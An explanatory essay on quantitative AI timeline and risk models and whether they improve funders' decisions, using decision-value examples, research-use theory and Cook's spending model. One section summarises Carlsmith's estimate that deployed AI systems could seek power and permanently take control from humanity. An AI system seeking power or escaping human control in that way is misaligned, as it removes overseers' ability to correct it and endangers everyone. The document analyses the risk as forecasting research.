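# Do quantitative AI forecasting models improve strategic and funding decisions? What the evidence shows and what would settle it

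## What are quantitative AI forecasting models, and who might act on them?

A quantitative AI forecasting model is an explicit calculation that turns assumptions about computing power, research progress or human behaviour into a forecast about artificial intelligence. Most of these models produce an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. A few give the probability of a catastrophe instead. The level is often transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Other forecasters use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable intellectual work.

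Researchers build quantitative AI forecasting models at least partly so that someone can use them. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review of her work on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Her long draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, presents the best-known timeline model.

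### How a timeline model works

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). If we knew how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system, and how many the best-funded AI project could buy in each future year, the forecast would be the first year in which that project could buy enough.

The first number is the hard one, since nobody has trained such a system. Cotra's way in was to treat the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and to ask how much computation went into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she wrote down six hypotheses. Two of them count a total directly: the operations in one brain from birth to age 32, or the operations in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. The other four start from the brain's processing speed and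 apply a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the system performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. K·P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, with K and α estimated from machine-learning theory and experience. H is the horizon length, which is how much the system must do before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. The horizon is short for handling a customer's phone call and long for learning a skill over several months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies the other terms, an error in H changes the result by the same factor.

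The weights in this table are Cotra's. The central estimates come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain, birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-speed network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
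| Genome | Brain-speed network, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-speed network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-speed network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than every hypothesis implies | – | 10% |

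The weights are judgments, and Cotra wrote that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She did adjust them for one piece of evidence. AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP and roughly a million dollars to train. If so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it already, so she removed the very low values. This eliminated about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis.

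Cotra estimated the second number by extending three trends, which Epoch AI lists. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the computation a given task needs every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these trends make about thirteen doublings a decade, or a factor of 8,000. A requirement ten thousand times larger can therefore be met about a decade later, or later still once the trends level off.

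Combining the hypotheses by weight gives a probability distribution for how much computation transformative AI would require. The probability that enough computation is available by a given year is the share of that distribution a project could afford by then. The results were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. These figures are now out of date, because she had moved her median to 2040 by 2022 and later data showed that the model had badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

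Cotra gave each trend a single best-guess value, with conservative and aggressive variants. Later modellers tend to give every uncertain input a range of values. A program picks one value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. If a tenth of the runs give a date before 2028, the model's probability of a date before 2028 is 10%. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, carries uncertainty about the inputs through to the output, but it doesn't account for inputs the modeller left out.

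### Feedback, coding and catastrophe

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's comparison between computation needed and computation available, and added a feedback loop. As AI does more of the research, better chips and algorithms arrive sooner, and so does the next generation of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043. The model also estimates takeoff speed. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the classic definition of this as the time from AGI to superintelligence. A planner may care more about that interval than about the date of AGI, because it is the time left to react once AGI has clearly arrived.

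The next family of models began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which narrates a possible arrival of superhuman AI. The supporting research published with it includes a timeline model in two variants, with medians in 2027 and 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians for AGI were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, released a successor called the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts every few months since.

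The successor's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The modellers first used time horizons to forecast this milestone. This measure, from the independent AI evaluator METR, rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But nobody could say which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

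The simplest version of these models needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that uplift was 2 in August 2026, meaning programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the forecast forward half a year to November 2027. That doubling time rests largely on what employees say about their own speed.

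Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, belongs to a different type. Carlsmith broke a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
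- Building a version that does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that is merely attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power, with very costly effects (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Because the factors are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, so a reader who disagrees with a factor can work out how much the total would change.

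### Surveys and judgmental forecasts

Many AI forecasts don't come from a quantitative model. In an expert survey, researchers each name a date or a probability and the organisers report the median. A judgmental forecast is a probability that a person or panel gives after weighing whatever seems relevant, without a full explicit model. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms pool these judgments from a crowd.

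Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

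A sceptic can also replace individual parts of a model. When Cotra announced her work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, one commenter compared it to a climate model, in contrast to extrapolating past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. The commenter argued that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can add a trend for data and still use the framework. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, did something close to this by comparing tournament forecasters' judgments with the inputs in Cotra's model.

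Still, the models are hard to separate from the judgment of the people who build and use them. Bio Anchors depends on weights that Cotra chose. The AI Futures Project publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which each forecaster adjusts the model's output for what it may have missed. In August 2026 three people working with the same model put their medians for the Automated Coder at November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. The forecast a funder gets from a model therefore depends a good deal on who chose its settings.

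### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their August forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in early November, which estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose to use alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

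Part of the evidence is a set of simple extrapolations, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. For the rest, the forecasters interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, left their August model unchanged, and kept only the simulated histories that match this speed-up. The median among those is February 2027. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A forecast based on so few of the runs deserves some caution, and the forecasters themselves looked for what the model had got wrong without settling on an explanation.

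Other forecasters interpreted the same report differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. She also noted that METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that extra computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. He added that automating AI research need not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every other field, which METR did not study.

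The gap is narrower than it used to be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation Patel hosted in late November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which counts as a long timeline by the standards of late 2026 but would have been a short one in 2020.

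### The decisions at stake

The models are meant to inform at least five kinds of choice.

- How fast a foundation spends. If transformative AI is two years away, money held back for the 2030s may come too late to affect how it goes. If it is twenty years away, spending most of the endowment now leaves little for a time when the problems may be better understood.
- Which projects it funds. A doctoral programme or a new research field pays off over a decade. Safety tests for the next generation of models pay off within months, and a high estimate of catastrophic risk strengthens the case for AI safety against other causes altogether.
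- What a government prepares for. Sarma and colleagues advise US agencies to write contingency plans for the early arrival of AGI and to fix triggers for revisiting them, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters also address governments directly: Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.
- When a company adds safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The word "expects" lets a forecast count as well as a measurement.
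- Which career a person picks. Someone worried about AI can spend six years training as a researcher or take a less specialised job this year, and the better choice depends partly on whether six years are available.

Some of these decision-makers can also change what the model forecasts. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but governments and AI companies could choose to slow down. Sarma and colleagues think this partly explains why decision-makers have used forecasts so little, since an official who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the timeline would change under different policies.

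## How does improving a decision differ from persuading someone?

Suppose a foundation reads a timeline model, slows its spending and cites the model when it explains why. This doesn't show that the forecast will turn out to be accurate, that the model influenced the foundation, which could have been planning to slow down anyway, or that the money will do more good than it would have done on the old schedule. Accuracy, influence and benefit could each be called usefulness, but a model can have one without the others. For example, a foundation might ignore an accurate forecast or change its budget because of a wrong one.

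In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and what then happens, which is roughly what most people mean by accuracy. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecasts. Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson, 2014), because they acquire value only by influencing their users' decisions. But that influence can also make decisions worse.

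### Decision value

Decision value puts a number on what Murphy calls value:

decision value = expected payoff of the action chosen with the model − expected payoff of the default choice

The default choice is what the decision-maker would have done without the model. Any money or staff time spent on the model is also subtracted from its benefit.

The idea comes from decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information. He was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures a message by how improbable it was, outside communications. By Shannon's measure, news that you have lost everything on the stock market carries as much information as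 news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. Howard argued that a decision-maker also has to consider what the event would cost.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its costs before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, whereas learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether to win. Similarly, a funder could mistakenly pay for the AI model that removes the most uncertainty when the answer to a narrower question would improve its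 grants more.

No real source of information can be worth more than the clairvoyant's perfect information about the same thing. In a 1968 paper from the same collection, James Matheson valued computation in the same way, including Monte Carlo simulation, a method timeline modellers now use. He argued that a calculation made to support a decision is valuable mainly because it improves that decision.

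### A funder with two options

Take a funder who must choose between spending fast and spending slowly. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units of good done.

| | Timelines are short | Timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Spend fast | 10 | 5 |
| Spend slowly | 4 | 8 |

Let p be the probability that timelines are short. Fast spending then has an expected payoff of 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, and slow spending has 8 − 4p. The two are equal at the switching point, p = 1/3. Above it the funder should spend fast, and below it slowly. The switching point is lower than one-half because spending slowly when timelines are short loses 6, while spending fast when they are long loses only 3.

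The funder starts at 50%, so its default choice is to spend fast, which has an expected payoff of 7.5, compared with 6 for spending slowly.

Now the funder consults a model that estimates the probability of short timelines. There is a 60% chance that its estimate will be 70% and a 40% chance that it will be 20%, so the average is 50%, which is where the funder started. The model is calibrated, meaning that timelines turn out to be short 70% of the time when it estimates 70%, and 20% of the time when it estimates 20%.

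- If the output is 70%, fast spending has an expected payoff of 8.5 and slow spending 5.2. The funder spends fast, as it would have done anyway.
- If the output is 20%, fast spending has an expected payoff of 6 and slow spending 7.2. The funder switches to slow spending and gains 1.2.

Before seeing the output, the funder can expect 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 7.98. The default would have earned 7.5, so the model's decision value is 0.48. All of it comes from the 20% output, which has a 0.4 chance of occurring and raises the expected payoff by 1.2. The 70% output changes the funder's belief a lot, and the funder may well feel that the model helped, but it doesn't change the action or the payoff. Perfect information would let the funder earn 10 when timelines are short and 8 when they are long, for an average of 9. That makes perfect information worth 1.5, and the model provides about a third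 of that.

Replace this model with one that always gives 20%, whatever the facts. It contains no information, but suppose the funder believes it. The funder spends slowly and expects 7.2. The real chance of short timelines is still 50%, so the expected payoff is really 6, a loss of 1.5 compared with the default. (The match with the value of perfect information is a coincidence of the numbers.)

By the funder's own calculation, this second model was a success, because slowing down would have gained 1.2 if the chance of short timelines really were 20%. So nobody can judge a model's value using only the probabilities it supplies. By that method, any model that moves someone who believes it past the switching point looks worth having.

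Either model can also lead to the same public record, in which the funder changed course and cited the model. This happens more often with the useless model, which makes the funder change course every time, than with the calibrated model, which does so only 40% of the time. Someone who compared models by counting such episodes would therefore rank the useless one first.

### Accuracy as a substitute

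A funder could try to avoid this trap by checking each model's past accuracy. With enough past cases, the check would identify the model that always gives 20%, but it is a poor guide to which of two genuine forecasting models is more useful.

A third model, also calibrated, gives 95% a quarter of the time and 35% the rest of the time. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so this model, with an expected score of 0.1825, is slightly more accurate than the model that gives 70% or 20%, which scores 0.19. But its decision value for this funder is zero, because 95% and 35% are both above one-third and the funder spends fast in either case.

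Meteorologists have found the same problem. Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is inherently nonlinear, and that if one treats quality as a single quantity, value may even fall as quality rises.

A funder with a switching point of 40% would slow down at 35%, so the model that is worthless to the first funder would have some value to the second. Weather forecasters calculate the switching point as a cost-loss ratio. If protection costs C and going unprotected in bad weather costs L, protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is above C/L. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, compares a single forecast of unusual temperatures with a set of 50 forecasts that together give a probability. The set provides greater value to a wider range of users. Publishing the full probability distribution for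 an AI timeline, instead of only its median, has a similar advantage. A funder who knows only that the median date is 2032 cannot tell whether the chance of AGI before 2030 is above or below one-third.

Two people can accept the same forecast, act differently and both be using it properly. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who give different weights to security risks and the benefits of innovation. They also list investments that they expect to be worth making on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. If that is right, no timeline forecast would change these choices, so even an excellent timeline model has no value for making them.

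### What people do with research

Social scientists came at the problem from the other end, by studying what officials do with the research they receive. Carol Weiss of Harvard complained in a 1979 paper of the conceptual confusion over what counts as "use", and extracted seven meanings of the term. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) lists four kinds of use from her work and adds a fifth from other scholars. Applied to AI forecasts, they look like this:

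- Instrumental use means applying research directly to a decision. A foundation sees a 20% chance of short timelines and moves grants into later years.
- Conceptual use means that research changes how people think about a problem. A grantmaker starts asking of every proposal whether it will pay off in time.
- Tactical use means citing research for or against a particular proposal, such as a bill to regulate AI companies.
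- Imposed use happens when a rule requires it, as when a company's safety policy obliges staff to act on a forecast.
- Symbolic use means collecting research with no real intention of acting on it, in order to win others over to a position already settled or to put off a decision.

Many writers count tactical use as symbolic and leave out imposed use, which gives the familiar trio of instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

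Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder*, describes instrumental use as a study inducing decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". A study can change a choice from the default in this way without having decision value. The funder who believed the model that always gives 20% made instrumental use of it by this definition, and lost 1.5.

A citation is even weaker evidence. Officials who use scientific information are more likely to be reinforcing an opinion they already had than adopting a new one, according to a review that the National Research Council quotes with approval. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to professional evaluators, Weiss offered one reason, which is that officials show their colleagues and the public that they are good decision-makers by commissioning studies and citing evidence. A study that offers a single best answer is often used to support one side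 of a dispute. Weiss also observed that after evaluators deliver their results, things usually seem to carry on much as they would have without the evaluation.

Evidence of how a model affected people has to come from behaviour that an outsider can observe, because their own accounts may be unreliable. The National Research Council warns that researchers can't observe what goes on in users' heads, and that users themselves probably can't sharply distinguish between the ways they use knowledge.

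### Four tests

The funder's example suggests four questions to put to any claim that a model improved a choice.

| Question | Sign of a better choice | Sign of persuasion only |
|---|---|---|
| Did the funder record its default choice first? | A dated plan exists from before the model's output arrived | The model first appears in the justification, after the decision |
| Would the opposite output have moved the choice the other way? | The funder also acts on outputs it dislikes | The funder cites the model only when it agrees |
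| Does the choice move when someone corrects the model? | A large enough correction reopens the decision | The funder keeps the decision and finds a new reason for it |
| Did results beat the default? | Over many choices, the funder does better than its recorded plans would have done | Nobody makes the comparison, or the funder counts only successes |

In the example, the funder would record its default in a single dated line reading "50% chance of short timelines, so spend fast." Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether the funder slowed down because of the model or was going to slow down anyway. It also helps to record the switching point, because a funder that committed to slowing down only if the probability of short timelines fell below one-third can't later cite a 70% output as its reason for changing strategy.

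But such a line can be hard to write. Weiss described decisions that nobody consciously makes, in which people in different offices take small steps that close off some options, and nobody sees until later that a decision has been made. An organisation that works like this has no obvious point at which to record its default, so someone has to create one, for instance by keeping a decision log.

Asking about the opposite output means checking whether the funder would respond to it and whether the model could produce it. A funder that would spend just as slowly at 70% as at 20% isn't using the model. If the funder would respond to 70% but the model always gives 20%, the defect is in the model. An outsider can check for this defect by giving the model inputs that describe much faster or much slower progress and seeing whether the output ever crosses the point at which the funder would change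 its spending.

Changing the settings of a real timeline model may be enough to reverse its output. For instance, the three forecasters who share the AI Futures Project's model reached medians more than two years apart. A funder that chooses a version after seeing the results can often find one that supports its plans, so it should name the version in advance. Another warning sign is that staff look for errors only when they dislike the answer, because the model will then tend to confirm what the organisation already thought.

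Corrections are probably the most practical of the four to study, because modellers revise their work so often. The reasons for a correction usually have nothing to do with what a particular funder wanted to hear, so the funder's response is informative. However, only some corrections should change how the funder spends. If fixing a bug moves the output from 70% to 50%, the funder in the example should keep spending fast. If the funder discovers that its model gives 20% regardless of the evidence, it should go back to 50% and to fast spending. It may have signed multi-year commitments in the meantime, so a study should look for the response in new grants.

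A funder who believes in a useless model could record its default decision, change course in good faith, be ready to change back, and still lose money. Those steps would show that the choice depended on the model, but showing that the choice was better requires comparing results.

A single result is very weak evidence. If the funder slows down when the calibrated model gives 20%, the funder gains 3 with probability 0.8 and loses 6 with probability 0.2. If the useless model gives 20%, slowing down gains 3 or loses 6 with equal probability. So the funder has an even chance of looking right after following the useless model, and a one-in-five chance of looking wrong after following the calibrated one. Even perfect information can lead to a worse result. In a 1967 sequel that Howard and Matheson also reprint, Howard returned to the company that learns its own costs before bidding. Learning them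 raises the company's expected profit, but has a 19/32 chance of leaving its actual profit unchanged and a 7/32 chance of reducing it.

Repeated choices would make it easier to tell whether the model helps. Over ten separate choices of this kind, slowing down on the calibrated model's advice would turn out better eight times on average, and a useless model would do that well only about 5.5% of the time. But AGI is a one-time event, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so a funder would have to test the model on smaller choices that resolve sooner, such as which safety tests to fund based on a forecast about next year's AI systems. Even then, the funder would need to estimate what the default would have achieved, which nobody can observe directly.

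### Persuading people of something true

Someone who thinks timelines are short might consider this distinction irrelevant. If transformative AI is close, then convincing governments and funders of that is good, whether or not they wrote down a default choice first.

Research on how research is used gives this objection considerable support. In a 1977 paper quoted by Conaway, Weiss found that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the standard picture of a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, looks up the evidence and applies it. The National Research Council mentions one case that fits this picture, the census, whose results translate almost by formula into seats in Congress. But it calls such cases uncommon, and cites an estimate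 that programmes backed by evidence received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

Ideas from research more often spread through staff briefings, expert commissions, the press and lobby groups, and change which problems and options people consider. Weiss called this enlightenment. Even symbolic use may contribute to it, because evidence is harder for one side in a dispute to ignore once the other side has cited it. If AI forecasts work this way, their largest effect might be that people who had never thought about short timelines now plan for them, and studying any single decision would not reveal this effect.

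This seems right as a description of how influence spreads, and decision value can account for it. Suppose the real chance of short timelines is 20%, and a magazine article convinces the funder of this. The funder slows down and gains 1.2, just as it would have after studying a model. Suppose instead that the real chance is 70% and the funder comes to believe that. The belief doesn't improve its spending decision, but it may affect other choices. A student who shares it, and who would skip a six-year training programme only if the chance were above 60%, now has a reason to skip it. The conceptual value of a forecast is the total of such gains over every choice the belief affects, minus the losses.

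The objection doesn't account for the losses, because it assumes that the belief is true. A funder who moves from 50% to 20% gains 1.2 if the real chance is 20% and loses 1.5 if it is 50%, and an observer who saw only the persuasion couldn't tell the two cases apart. In a passage that the National Research Council quotes, Weiss warned that many of the ideas that spread are oversimplified or wrong, and that the process may come to resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment. Evidence that a model changed many minds therefore counts in its favour only alongside separate evidence that it moved them closer to the truth, and the truth about AI timelines is the main thing in dispute.

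A widely believed forecast can also change the events it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare AI timelines with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and firms kept to the curve partly because they expected their competitors to. Such a forecast can be valuable because it coordinates people, apart from any information it contains. Shared AI timelines could help coordinate safety research in the same way, but they could also draw money and talent into AI development and make the predicted advances arrive sooner. A true forecast might then improve one funder's choice but, through its effect on AI companies, leave everyone, including that funder, with less time to prepare.

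## How much could a better AI timeline be worth to a funder?

In practice, funders spend some percentage of their capital each year, and can raise or lower it as their beliefs change. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) used a model to calculate what that percentage should be for money meant to make AGI go well. They concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. Two months later, Cook used the same model to estimate how much a more accurate timeline would be worth.

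### The spending model

The model has a single funder, who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.) The funder can buy research, which covers technical knowledge and trained researchers, or influence over whoever develops AGI. It invests whatever it doesn't spend:

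dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

M is the funder's capital, r is the rate at which capital grows, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. Research then accumulates:

dR/dt = x_R^η · R^α + λR

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook put it at 0.3, so doubling the research budget produces only about 1.23 times (2^0.3) as much new research, which is a reason to spread spending over many years. The exponent α determines whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and a negative λ means old research gradually loses relevance. Influence follows a similar equation, but its returns diminish faster, half of it disappears in about three years, and its price rises as more people compete to sway AI developers.

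Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness. If AGI arrives in year t, the probability that it goes well, Q(t), is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline, so each year's preparedness counts in proportion to the probability that AGI arrives that year. The discount rate d, which Cook set at 2% a year, accounts for other catastrophes that might make the work useless. At that rate, a good outcome in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

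Saving is attractive in this model because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the movement's capital was growing by 20% a year, slowing over time to 8.5%. A short timeline makes saving less attractive, since money still invested when AGI arrives does no good. The table gives the approximate best spending rate, as a share of capital per year, for 2022 to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chance that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022.

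| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

At medium difficulty, moving the median timeline from 2040 to 2030 more than doubles the best spending rate. But all nine rates are above 3%, so a funder who was spending 3% in 2022 and accepted the model should have spent more under any of these timelines. The funder needed a forecast only to decide how much more to spend.

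The high rates also depend on single best guesses for many of the model's roughly 40 inputs, and Cook admitted thinking about some of them for only five minutes. When Cook later replaced most of the guesses with ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year.

### What a change of belief is worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated the value of timeline information by comparing a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with a median of 2039. Cook found the best spending schedule for each timeline, then calculated how well both schedules would do if each timeline were correct. These are the values of U, the discounted probability that AGI goes well, for a problem of medium difficulty.

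| | Short timeline is correct | Medium timeline is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best schedule for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best schedule for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder that is sure of the medium timeline follows the medium schedule. If it becomes sure of the short timeline and switches to the short schedule, U rises from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. A funder that was sure of the short timeline, becomes sure of the medium one, and switches schedules gains 35%.

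The summary at the top of Cook's post reverses these figures, giving 40% for moving to the short timeline and 20% for moving to the medium one. The results section matches the table, and Cook writes there that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. Cook adds that actual spending in 2022 was below even the medium schedule. A funder newly convinced of short timelines would therefore have found more good opportunities still open, and might have gained more than 20%.

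Smaller changes of belief are worth much less. Moving the probability of the short timeline by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing, and even a move from 40% to 60% gains very little. A funder that can adjust its spending rate, rather than choose between only two options, usually responds to a slightly different belief with a slightly different rate. A rate close to the best one does almost as well.

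The gains of 20% and 35% also assume a funder who starts out certain of the wrong timeline. A funder deciding whether to pay for a forecast needs to estimate the gain before seeing the answer, and Cook's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the funder gives each timeline a 50% chance. The medium schedule has an expected U of (0.178 + 0.172)/2 = 0.175. If the funder could learn the correct timeline first, its expected U would be (0.213 + 0.172)/2 = 0.1925, which is 10% higher. The best schedule for a 50% belief does at least as well as the medium schedule, so knowing the timeline would add at most 10%. For other starting beliefs, this maximum never exceeds about 11%, and it is about 2% for a funder who is already 90% sure of either timeline.

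A 10% gain in U is still large. In one of Cook and Corlouer's tests, adding 10% to the funder's starting capital raises U by 4.7%, and adding 50% raises it by 22%. A 10% gain in U is thus worth roughly as much as a fifth more starting capital, or about $900 million on the $4 billion they assumed. The test used a different timeline, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even a 1% gain would be worth about $85 million by the same conversion, which would pay for many timeline models.

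### Valuing a model with a model

This is somewhat circular, because it uses one uncertain model to estimate the value of another. Like the funder who trusted the model that always gives 20%, Cook's method also judges both schedules by the funder's new belief, so a change of mind can never appear as a loss.

Adopting the wrong timeline can cause a large loss. If the medium timeline is correct but a model leads a funder to adopt the short one, U falls from 0.172 to 0.127, a loss of 26%, whereas Cook's method would record a gain of 20%. The opposite mistake lowers U by 16%. On these numbers, a funder choosing between the two schedules should prefer the short-timeline schedule only if the short timeline has more than a 56% chance of being correct.

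Different assumptions about spending also lead to very different rates. In an earlier model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if the median date for AGI is only ten years away. With a median around 2050 the rate peaks at 3%, and with a median a century away the funder spends nothing for the first fifty years. Shorter timelines mean faster spending in both models. In the earlier model, though, money left over after AGI arrives can still do some good, and spending was much faster in a draft that gave this money no value.

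In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder gets no value from leftover money. Cook has since written that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence, which favours giving faster, and *Contra MacAskill on saving money* likewise urges donors to spend while humans still have some power. With a ten-year timeline, the gap between the two models' spending rates is at least as large as the gap between the rates for a 2030 and a 2050 median in Cook and Corlouer's model. A funder who is unsure whether money will matter after AGI might therefore learn more by studying that question than by buying a better timeline.

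A reviewer of Cook and Corlouer's model found a more basic problem. The model has an optional "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder quickly spends part of its remaining money. A six-month warning raises U by 36%, about as much as the 35% gain from correcting a mistaken certainty in the short timeline. But the model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. Entering the same budget in dollars instead of millions of dollars would make spending before the alarm appear about 32 times more productive relative to spending after it.

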